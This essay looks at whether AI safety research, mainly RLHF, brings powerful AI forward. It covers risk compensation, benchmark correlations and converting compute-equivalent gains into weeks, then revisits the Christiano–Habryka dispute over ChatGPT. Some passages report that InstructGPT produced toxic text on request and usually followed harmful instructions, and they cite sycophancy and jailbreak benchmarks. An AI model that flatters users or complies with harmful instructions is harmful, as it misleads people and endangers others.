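Making a system safer can lead people to use it more widely or less carefully, an effect known as risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests RLHF as an example. RLHF makes models more reliable, which may make developers comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would.

Nathan Barnard explains why this could be harmful. A company cannot make money from a cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies, and its managers will not launch a system if they expect to die as a result. But they bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so they will accept more risk than they should. Suppose a company will deploy a system if the risk of catastrophe is below 5 per cent, but the benefits to society justify a risk of only 1 per cent. Safety research that cuts the risk from 8 to 3 per cent then leads the company to deploy a system that is still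 too risky.

If alignment is easy, this is less of a problem. If the risk was already 0.1 per cent, the company would have deployed the system anyway, and society would have wanted it to. Barnard's worst case is one where alignment is very hard and the people in charge do not realise it.

Competition can produce a similar effect without a fixed threshold. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues of the trade-off between safety and performance. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* introduces the model with a hypothetical breakthrough that can align many, but not all, AI systems with little loss of performance. All the relevant companies and governments learn how to use it, yet several years later the systems companies deploy are as risky as before. This can happen because a developer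 can use the breakthrough either to make the same system safer or to build a more powerful system at the old level of risk. If its competitors choose power, it may feel it has to do the same.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* argues that selfish actors, even if they value their own survival, should be willing to take larger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. It concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because doing so can make these actors willing to take a gamble they would otherwise have refused.

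If alignment is easy, wider use mainly increases the dangers that alignment doesn't remove. If twice as many people use a model and the same share try to misuse it, there will be twice as many attempts, along with roughly twice as much ordinary benefit. Whether the extra use is harmful depends on how well the developer prevents misuse and how much of the harm falls on people outside the company. A funder should count the effect of wider use separately from acceleration, since it can happen even if powerful AI arrives no sooner.

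### When a week is a cost, neutral or a gain

The cost per week in the net-value formula can be negative, because an earlier arrival of powerful AI can do good as well as harm. An example shows how easily the sign changes. About 1.2 million people die each week. Suppose powerful AI would prevent half of those deaths as soon as it arrived, so an arrival one week earlier would save 600,000 lives. Suppose also that losing a week of preparation slightly raises the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people. The figures are invented, except for the current number of deaths and the population.

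| Extra risk from losing one week | Lives saved | Expected lives lost | Result of arriving one week earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 percentage points | 600,000 | 400,000 | Gain of 200,000 lives |
| 0.0075 percentage points | 600,000 | 600,000 | Neutral |
| 0.01 percentage points | 600,000 | 800,000 | Cost of 200,000 lives |

The extra risk from losing a week depends on how much people would have achieved in it. Suppose war and engineered pandemics have a 4 per cent chance of killing everyone if AI arrives now, and eight years of steady preparation would halve that chance. Each week of preparation then removes about 0.005 percentage points, so an earlier arrival is a gain. If the same preparation would take only two years, each week removes about 0.02 points, and losing a week is a clear cost. Christiano similarly says that losing a week in 2018 was not a major cost, partly because people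 were doing so little to reduce AI risk.

The result also depends on what the funder values. Suppose the catastrophe would also prevent 8 billion future people from living, and the funder counts them equally with people alive today. The expected loss in the top row then doubles to 800,000, turning the net gain into a net loss. Replaceability usually changes the size of the result but not its sign. If others would soon have made the same advance, so that AI arrives one day earlier instead of seven, the lives saved and the risk added are both about a seventh as large.

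If alignment is easy, the effect of one week's acceleration therefore depends on these conditions:

- **It is a cost** if people would have used the week to reduce the remaining risks by more than the earlier benefits are worth. This is most likely when slow work on treaties or defences is already under way, when the spillover makes the later transition faster, or when the funder gives great weight to future generations.
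- **It is roughly neutral** if the earlier benefits and the lost preparation are about equal. The effect is also close to zero if others would have made the advance at almost the same time, or if faster progress now leads to equally slower progress later.
- **It is a gain** if aligned AI would quickly save lives or reduce other dangers, and people would have done little with the extra week. A gain is also more likely if an earlier start makes the later transition slower, or if governments and companies can prepare properly only once they have more capable systems to work with.

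## Measuring a capability gain and converting it into time

How much an earlier arrival matters depends on how much earlier it is. To estimate a project's acceleration, a funder can work through five steps:

1. Decide which gains to count.
2. Measure how large they are.
3. Convert them into time.
4. Allow for what others would soon have discovered anyway.
5. Compare the answer with an estimate for safety research as a whole.

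Every step involves guesswork. A funder can use the result to judge whether a project brings powerful AI forward by hours or by months, but can seldom learn anything more precise from it.

### Choosing which gains to count

Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, counts only gains in general capabilities as capabilities spillover from safety research. He accepts that safety makes products more valuable and that this could bring danger closer, but he considers the effect very small compared with working on capabilities directly. General capabilities are also easier to measure. For image recognition, he uses accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. Training a model to withstand pictures altered to fool it lowers this accuracy, so it has no spillover by his measure.

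Paul Christiano objects that this leaves out the large gains in usefulness that can come from work on reliability or honesty, though he doesn't conclude that such work is harmful. He thinks people who worry about spillovers often use "capabilities" to mean anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term, and that they rarely offer numbers to show that it matters.

Usefulness speeds up progress only through the money it brings in, so a funder should estimate it separately from general capabilities and add the two only after converting both to weeks.

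Some projects need to be divided into parts before their capability gains are measured. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) split truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and honesty. Greater accuracy is a capability gain, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead.

They also provide a checklist for researchers to fill in about their own papers. Its questions about spillovers are, in simpler words:

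- How does the work improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?
- How might it speed up general capabilities or bring catastrophic risks closer?
- Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually work on?
- Does it help with general goals such as prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning, helpfulness or following clear instructions?
- Does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict how well people do at the task?
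- Does it improve safety along with other capabilities, or as a result of improving them?

These questions help find possible spillovers but don't measure their size, and researchers have an interest in giving reassuring answers. A model that is more helpful or better at following instructions is also more useful, so even this checklist doesn't cleanly separate alignment gains from capability gains.

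### What correlations between benchmarks can show

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring how a safety technique affects both safety and general capabilities. The most direct way is to compare one model's scores on capability benchmarks (standard tests) before and after applying the technique. A better-known method compares many models, and its results are easy to misread.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capabilities. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on capability benchmarks covering areas such as mathematics, common sense and medical knowledge. After putting the scores on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. This combination, the first principal component, accounted for about 71 per cent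 of the variation. A model's capabilities score is its value on this component.

They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100 per cent if the rankings are identical, zero if they are unrelated and −100 per cent if one is the reverse of the other. The table gives some of the results. A higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

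| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
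| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with each other, so MT-Bench looks much like another capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40 per cent as low. They warn that companies can present ordinary capability gains as safety progress by reporting scores on highly correlated benchmarks, a practice they call safetywashing.

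A high correlation between a property and capabilities does not show that research on the property makes models more capable. Developers who use more compute usually get models that are better at both mathematics and recognising moral norms, so the two scores rise together, but someone could still improve one without the other. The Brier score, for example, combines accuracy and calibration. Across chat models it had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, yet a technique that only corrects a model's stated confidence can improve its Brier score without making it more accurate. A low correlation does not rule out a spillover either, because research on jailbreaks could still produce a more efficient way to train models.

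The correlation is more useful for estimating marginal safety benefit. If a property improves whenever models become more capable, future models will probably have more of it without research aimed at it. Ren and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to focus on problems that will persist as models grow. If alignment is easy, a high correlation is some evidence that a project is redundant, but a funder still has to measure its spillover separately.

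Later work suggests caution even about this use. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined a benchmark on which models judge whether records of AI agents' actions are safe. They compared the share of harmless records that each model recognised with its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The correlation was 0.85 for the first nine models but only 0.16 for 20. It was 0.71 with a measure that also gave credit for recognising unsafe records. The choice of models and scoring rule can therefore determine whether a benchmark seems to measure capabilities.

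A benchmark's name is also a poor guide to what it measures. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models and found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias test that companies report for new models, was more closely related to reasoning than to other measures of bias. By contrast, *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models' tendency towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. This fits a distinction Ren and colleagues tentatively draw between what a model knows and how it tends to behave.

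### Measuring compute-equivalent gain

To convert a technique's effect into time, a funder needs to know how much extra training compute it is worth. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate the compute-equivalent gain as follows:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute *C*, without the technique.
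2. Measure its performance with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that a model without the technique would need to perform equally well.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

One of their examples is close to the process-oriented learning that Anthropic lists as safety research. Researchers trained a model to choose the best of many proposed solutions to a math problem. Giving it feedback on each step of a solution, instead of only on the final answer, raised performance by about 8 percentage points. A model with about 200 times as much training compute gained 20 points. If performance rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, the feedback was equivalent to about an eightfold increase in training compute (200^(8/20)).

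Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5, and some above 20. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) put the gain from early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, at about 10 on science and mathematics tests. Reasoning models were a major advance, so a safety project with a similar gain across all tasks would be extraordinary.

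Large numbers are often misleading for one of these reasons:

- **The benchmark is narrow.** Extra compute improves performance on most tasks, while many techniques help with only a few. Estimates for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, run from no gain on many language tests to over 3,900 at following instructions.
- **Extra compute barely helps.** If larger models hardly do better on a test, even a small improvement seems to be worth a huge amount of compute. One estimate for a mathematics model came to 1,200,000, and Davidson and colleagues think some of these figures are implausibly high.
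- **The comparison is unfair.** The larger model may use a different design or have had too little training data for its size. Researchers may also report the tests on which their technique does best.

The gain can also depend on the model's scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the LSTM, an older design. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reports from its results that the transformer's advantage grew from 6.3-fold to 26-fold when training compute increased 30-fold. A test on a small model could therefore greatly understate a technique's value to a leading developer, though it would overstate that value if the technique's benefits shrink with scale.

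A funder also can't find the joint effect of several techniques by multiplying their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues got 21.7 when they multiplied the separate gains from the changes they studied, but the gain was only 7.9 when they tested the changes together. A new safety technique may likewise add little to a model whose developers already use something similar.

### Converting the gain into time

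Effective compute is the amount of training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better methods and data. Suppose it normally grows *g*-fold each year. A technique with a compute-equivalent gain of *k* then puts developers where they would otherwise have been *t* years later, where *g* to the power *t* equals *k*. This gives:

*t* = ln *k* / ln *g*

For example, if *k* is 5 and *g* is 10, the technique is worth 0.70 years, or a little over eight months.

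Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the figures needed to estimate the current *g*. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows training compute for leading language models growing fivefold a year. Its best guess for efficiency, from February 2026, is a tenfold improvement each year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Multiplying the two central figures gives a *g* of about 50, and using the ends of the efficiency range gives 10 and 250.

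| Gain in effective compute (*k*) | *g* = 10 | *g* = 50 | *g* = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.2 weeks | 1.3 weeks | 0.9 weeks |
| 2 | 16 weeks | 9 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 5 | 36 weeks | 21 weeks | 15 weeks |
| 10 | 52 weeks | 31 weeks | 22 weeks |

The faster AI is already advancing, the less time a given gain is worth. If we count only the fivefold yearly growth in training compute, a fivefold gain is worth a full year, more than twice the central estimate of 21 weeks.

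Estimates of efficiency growth vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that imply roughly a three- or fourfold improvement each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the research organisation MIRI, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about 60-fold a year. The 60-fold figure is for matching what other developers have already achieved, and efficiency at that may improve faster than the best models do.

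Gundlach and colleagues also found that progress can look exponential when compared with one older method and be zero compared with another, so *k* and *g* should use the same baseline as far as possible. A gain over an obsolete method is weak evidence of how far the technique would advance today's best models.

The formula gives an upper limit, because it assumes that the technique improves everything and that leading developers adopt it immediately. The eightfold gain from step-by-step feedback would be worth 28 weeks if it applied to all tasks. If mathematics is instead one of ten equally important abilities and the other nine don't improve, the average gain is worth 2.8 weeks. The ten equal abilities are invented to simplify the example, but without some adjustment of this kind, a good result on one test can look like months of general progress.

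Epoch AI's data also allow a rough check that doesn't use compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, and the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. A technique that raises that score by one point therefore adds about 3.7 weeks of progress at that rate. Few projects can measure their effect on the best model, but a funder can ask whether a one-point rise is plausible.

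### Allowing for replaceability

If others would have found the same technique a year later, most of the effect may disappear. Let *L* be the time until others would have found it, and *A* the time until powerful AI arrives if the project goes ahead. Assuming that developers adopt the technique as soon as anyone finds it, the acceleration is:

the smaller of *t* and *L* − *A*, or zero if *A* is greater than *L*

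Suppose a technique is worth 21 weeks of progress and others would have found it in a year. If powerful AI arrives in five years, developers would have had the technique for four years by then, so finding it early causes no direct acceleration. If powerful AI arrives in nine months, the acceleration is 13 weeks, because others would have found the technique 13 weeks later. If it arrives in three months, the acceleration is the full 21 weeks. Spillovers therefore matter more when powerful AI is close.

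Early discovery can still have lasting effects. A successful product may attract investment that pays for chips and data centres, or a new idea may lead to others. A funder can treat a permanent increase in training compute as a separate gain. If *g* is 50, a 10 per cent increase in the leading developers' compute is worth 1.3 weeks, and a 0.1 per cent increase is worth about two hours. A funder can include usefulness in the same way, by estimating how much extra compute the added revenue or investment would pay for, leaving out money that AI companies would have received anyway.

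The hardest part is estimating when others would have found the technique. Useful evidence includes whether other groups were already working on it, whether they had a commercial reason to finish, and whether similar tools existed. Hendrycks and Mazeika apply this reasoning to a set of text adventure games that test whether AI agents behave morally. To run the experiments in a reasonable time, the researchers had modified a popular software library to generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently. This helped general capabilities research, but Hendrycks and Mazeika judged the effect small because other tools already gave similar speedups.

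How quickly rivals catch up is a less reliable guide. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 6–7 months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to matching OpenAI's o1 within months, perhaps partly by training on the outputs of stronger models. But followers know something is possible and can often copy how it was done, and they might have needed much longer to discover it themselves.

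Since replaceability also reduces the safety benefit, a funder must use the same *L* when estimating it.

### Checking the result against the whole field

Christiano roughly estimates that if 10 per cent of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about spillovers, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 per cent. He thinks that even 10 per cent more people working directly on capabilities would speed it up by only about 3 per cent, because each additional researcher contributes less and progress depends heavily on compute. Safety researchers would have a smaller effect because they aren't trying to speed up progress.

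Progress that is 1 per cent faster for five years gains 0.05 years, or about 2.6 weeks. By Christiano's estimate, the whole field would contribute at most this much in that time. If the field employed 1,000 people (a number chosen for illustration), each would bring powerful AI forward by about five minutes per year of work.

The estimate for step-by-step feedback was 2.8 weeks before adjusting for replaceability, slightly more than this limit for the entire field. A funder who gets a result like that should recheck the earlier steps. It is more likely that the benchmark was too narrow, or that others would soon have found the technique, than that the project is exceptional.

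Christiano calls his estimate a rough argument and says people should look at the facts of each case. Critics reply that safety researchers have produced some unusually valuable ideas, including human feedback, so a few projects could matter far more than their share of the workforce suggests. Christiano answers that when people concerned about safety have sped up AI, they have done so almost entirely by deliberately trying to advance capabilities. His main example is OpenAI's training of GPT-3, which he does not regard as a by-product of safety research.

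Past efficiency gains give both sides some support. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the gains they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: adopting transformers and better balancing model size against training data. Most of the other changes they tested were worth less than a doubling of compute. If the effects of safety research are similarly uneven, the average overstates the acceleration from a typical project and greatly understates it for a rare breakthrough. In that case, a sensible starting estimate for an ordinary project is minutes or hours. An estimate of several weeks needs specific evidence that leading developers would adopt the technique, that it would improve their models across many tasks, and that nobody else would have found it before powerful AI arrived.

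## Applying the method to RLHF and commercial chatbots

RLHF is a good first case for this method because safety researchers developed it, companies built very successful products with it, and people who followed the work closely have estimated how much it sped up the arrival of powerful AI. Their estimates range from a few days for one researcher's contribution to almost four months for ChatGPT.

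### From Atari games to ChatGPT

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) traces RLHF to revealed preference theory in economics, which infers what people want from what they choose. Paul Christiano and his co-authors popularised its present form in 2017, using simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano had considered using feedback generated by a program, which would have been enough to show that a model could learn from a practical amount of feedback. Dario Amodei, then his manager at OpenAI, persuaded him that feedback from people would be more convincing.

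Geoffrey Irving then started a larger team at OpenAI that applied RLHF to language models, beginning with tasks such as summarising text. After a follow-up project, the method seemed ready for products, and some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's own. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the result, InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows written instructions. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after training it with the same methods and slightly different data. For this data, people wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. By 2023, RLHF was also part of the training of Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat.

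### The three training steps

GPT-3 learned to predict the next word of text from the internet, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. In one example chosen by Ouyang and colleagues, a user asks in French for a story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

The training that made the difference had three steps:

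1. **Copying good answers.** About 40 contractors wrote answers to prompts, some of which came from OpenAI's customers and the rest from the contractors themselves. GPT-3 then learned to imitate these answers, a process called supervised fine-tuning. The data covered about 13,000 prompts.
2. **Predicting preferences.** For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A second network, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the answers they preferred.
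3. **Training towards high scores.** The fine-tuned model answered 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO made high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model's scores have a precise meaning. If it gives answer A a score of *r*<sub>A</sub> and answer B a score of *r*<sub>B</sub>, it predicts that a contractor will prefer A with probability:

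1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

A lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance that the contractor prefers A, and a lead of two points means 88 per cent.

In the third step, the model tries to maximise its score minus a penalty:

score − β × log(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)

The old probability comes from the model after step 1, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) compares the penalty to an elastic band that holds the model close to its original capabilities.

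Step 1 is ordinary supervised learning, and any company with good example answers can do it. RLHF adds steps 2 and 3. To measure the spillover from RLHF research, a funder should therefore compare InstructGPT with the model produced by step 1. Comparing it with the original GPT-3 would also include the effect of the example answers.

### What InstructGPT gained and lost

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3 had a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions. On tasks such as writing summaries, where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT made something up 21 per cent of the time,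 compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

The training also lowered the model's scores on tests of reading comprehension, common sense, and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this an alignment tax, a loss of performance that comes from aligning a model. They recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original kind of training into step 3, but InstructGPT still scored lower than GPT-3 on reading comprehension and translation.

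By 2022, RLHF had mainly produced a model that did what its users asked, and its safety gains were narrower than its gains in usefulness. InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful answers, but this advantage disappeared without such a request. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more of it than GPT-3. It was also no less biased. It usually followed harmful instructions, because the contractors who supplied its training data had put helpfulness first.

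This took very little compute. The unit in the table, a petaflop/s-day, is the work a computer does in one day at a million billion operations a second.

| Training | Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Share of GPT-3's training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Step 1, supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Step 3, reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.6% |

Davidson and colleagues estimate that training InstructGPT took about 0.31 per cent as much compute as training GPT-3, but the figures from Ouyang and colleagues give 1.8 per cent. The two estimates agree on step 1 (supervised fine-tuning) but differ on step 3 (reinforcement learning). For step 3, Davidson and colleagues counted the words the model processed, which probably misses much of the compute used to generate answers, score them and train on some of the original data. Even the higher figure is small, although it leaves out the contractors'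 pay and the experiments before the final run.

Ouyang and colleagues concluded from these numbers that, for the tasks OpenAI's customers cared about, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. Critics can cite this as a clear statement that alignment research was increasing the value of the product.

### Why a 130-fold gain was not worth two years

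Davidson and colleagues used the contractors' preferences to estimate how much extra training compute each improvement was worth. The last column of the table converts their figures into time with the formula from the previous section, assuming that effective compute grows tenfold a year.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Naive acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Giving GPT-3 a good prompt | Over 130 | Over 2.1 years |
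| Adding supervised fine-tuning | Over 30 | Over 1.5 years |
| Adding RLHF | Over 130 | Over 2.1 years |
| Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF together | Over 3,900 | Over 3.6 years |

If the third row were right, RLHF would be one of the largest advances in the history of AI. Even at the faster growth rate of recent years, about 50-fold a year, it would be equal to 15 months of growth.

The first row shows that the method goes wrong here. Two OpenAI researchers found the prompt in a competition, for which each spent an hour trying ideas on GPT-3. By the same arithmetic, those two hours brought powerful AI forward by more than two years. The method overstates the value of anything other than size that helped GPT-3 follow instructions, because larger versions were only slightly better at it.

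The measure also favours RLHF because the third training step optimises for what the contractors judged, which is why Davidson and colleagues call their figure overly optimistic. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred the model about as often as those who had, so it had not merely learned the tastes of the people who trained it. But they too judged whether an answer was pleasing and followed the instructions, and a model can improve at this without getting better at science or planning.

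Davidson and colleagues found little or no gain on most language benchmarks. They found gains of over 130-fold on three, including TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, because the smallest InstructGPT beat the largest GPT-3. But Ouyang and colleagues found that the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 of the same size. If both comparisons concern the same version of InstructGPT, the smallest GPT-3 must also have beaten the largest one. The gain on TruthfulQA would then come from larger models doing worse, rather than from RLHF.

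Averaging across abilities does not correct an inflated estimate like this. If following instructions were one of ten equally important abilities, and the other nine stayed the same, the average would be 11 weeks instead of 2.1 years, but one tenth of a badly inflated figure can still be far too large. A direct test of general capabilities is a better starting point.

### What preference training adds to ability

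OpenAI ran such a test on GPT-4, comparing its scores on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before and after RLHF (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023).

| Exam | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| US chemistry olympiad, local section | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| GRE, quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| LSAT | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| SAT, mathematics | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| AP Art History | 72.5% | 66.2% |
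| SAT, writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |
| **Average of all exams** | **73.7%** | **74.0%** |

The gains and losses almost cancel out, and the remaining difference of 0.3 points could easily be due to chance. If it is real, and if ten times as much training compute would raise the average by 10 points (an invented figure), RLHF would be equivalent to about 7 per cent more compute, or 11 days of progress if compute grows tenfold each year. OpenAI did not make the same comparison for written answers, because the RLHF model's ability to follow instructions would probably have given it an advantage. Paying customers do benefit from that advantage, but it counts as usefulness.

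Other evidence also suggests that how much people like a model's responses and how much the model knows can change separately. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on selected conversations. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, improved, while its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, changed little.

Preference training can even reduce ability on hard problems, because it makes a model's answers less varied. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that RLHF greatly overrepresents the majority's preference when people disagree. This follows from the formulas above. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, and 60 per cent of people prefer the first. The reward model learns odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1. The third step raises these odds to the power 1/β. Developers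 typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the odds become 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives the first answer 98 per cent of the time.

Customers usually want this consistency. But trying a difficult problem many times only helps if the attempts differ, and a model that has lost its variety may keep making the same mistake.

A higher score after training also doesn't show whether the model became more reliable at something it could already do or gained an ability it could not previously reach. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) calls the first elicitation and the second creation. InstructGPT's answers to questions about computer code look like elicitation, because code was a tiny part of its fine-tuning data and GPT-3 already answered the published example question about half the time. If RLHF mostly elicits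 existing abilities, it uses up some of the overhang of unused potential, which could make later progress less sudden.

### How many weeks ChatGPT cost

RLHF's direct effect on general capabilities was therefore small. Its larger effect was financial, and Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued about that effect in early 2023.

Christiano had written that RLHF was not very important to AI companies' income, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. Habryka found this claim baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. His best guess was that it had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have.

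Christiano thought the figure was far too high. He doubted that ChatGPT's reception had raised even OpenAI's valuation by $10 billion, since the company had other valuable products and GPT-4 was on its way. OpenAI also already had a large backer. Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT* reports that the company built its technology with billions from Microsoft. Christiano added that if people gave every important event in AI this much credit, the effects would add up to far more than the total variation in investment.

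Habryka answered with a calculation:

1. Total investment in AI in 2023 would be about $200–500 billion, counting what companies such as Google spent internally.
2. Investment varies by about half from year to year, and about half of that variation depends on which products succeed. This leaves $50–125 billion for products to explain.
3. ChatGPT would have to account for 8–20 per cent of this amount to be responsible for $10 billion, which seemed reasonable for the most successful AI product so far.

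Christiano was probably happy to accept the $10 billion figure once he saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment. He also corrected his own objection, noting that variances add up rather than the effects themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent events could each have moved it by $10 billion.

Another participant thought the total was inflated. If a large technology company spent $50 billion a year on AI, with two dollars of equipment for every dollar of pay, it could employ about 55,000 people at $300,000 each, which would be a large part of its workforce. The participant suggested about $50 billion for all the major companies together. A smaller total makes it less likely that ChatGPT added $10 billion, but if it did, the proportional increase was much larger.

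The two then estimated how much sooner the money would bring powerful AI. An extra $10 billion would be 2–5 per cent of Habryka's total. Christiano guessed that a lasting increase of this size would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, and a one-year increase by less than a week. Allowing for ChatGPT's other effects, he estimated that powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

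Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. He thought each dollar ChatGPT attracted was three to five times as harmful as the average dollar spent on AI, because more of the money would go directly towards building very powerful systems. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. He worried more about the number of companies in the race than about the lost weeks, because he expected Microsoft and Google to be less careful than the laboratories then in the lead and to make regulation harder.

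The conversion formula helps show where they disagree. If 2–5 per cent more investment permanently buys 2–5 per cent more training compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, powerful AI arrives three to eight days sooner. Multiplying the increase by three to five, as Habryka does, gives 6–25 per cent more compute, which brings powerful AI forward by about one to five weeks. By this calculation, the extra investment accounts for less than a third of his estimate, and the rest has to come from the race, which is much harder to measure.

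The release dates of ChatGPT and GPT-4 provide another check on Habryka's estimate. Christiano argued that ChatGPT had such an impact because people had not noticed how good language models had become, and that they would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If he is right, ChatGPT brought the surge of interest forward by no more than 15 weeks, and powerful AI by less, because AI progress depends on more than investment. Habryka's upper figure would then be too high. But GPT-4 might have attracted less attention, or arrived in a less accessible form, if ChatGPT had not already found a huge audience. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, faster growth than its analysts could recall for any consumer internet application. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half when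 he read this.

### Separating the technique from the release

Both estimates are for ChatGPT, and only part of ChatGPT's effect was due to RLHF. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of the effect. Christiano thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had used only supervised training on good conversations. He gave more weight to how easily ordinary users could try ChatGPT and talk to it directly. OpenAI had offered its earlier models mainly to software developers.

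People who built ChatGPT tend to support Christiano on this. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it* (2023), OpenAI's John Schulman recalls that ChatGPT barely differed from earlier models on standard benchmarks. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, says the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. These points don't settle how much RLHF mattered, because the earlier models had also been trained with human feedback, and benchmarks can miss what makes a conversation good. One participant in the 2023 argument had tested an earlier OpenAI model, which had only supervised training, in small versions of the Turing test. That model did poorly, and ChatGPT seemed clearly better on the day it came out.

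A company can develop RLHF without releasing a product that uses it. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic's RLHF work and capable assistant caused no rush of investment that year. A safety researcher who improves a training method does not decide whether a company turns it into a free public product. The research still makes such a product possible, so some of the acceleration should be attributed to it, but far less than if the release had followed automatically.

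### Whether others would have managed without it

How much of ChatGPT's effect belongs to RLHF depends on what companies would have used instead. Several other models give some evidence.

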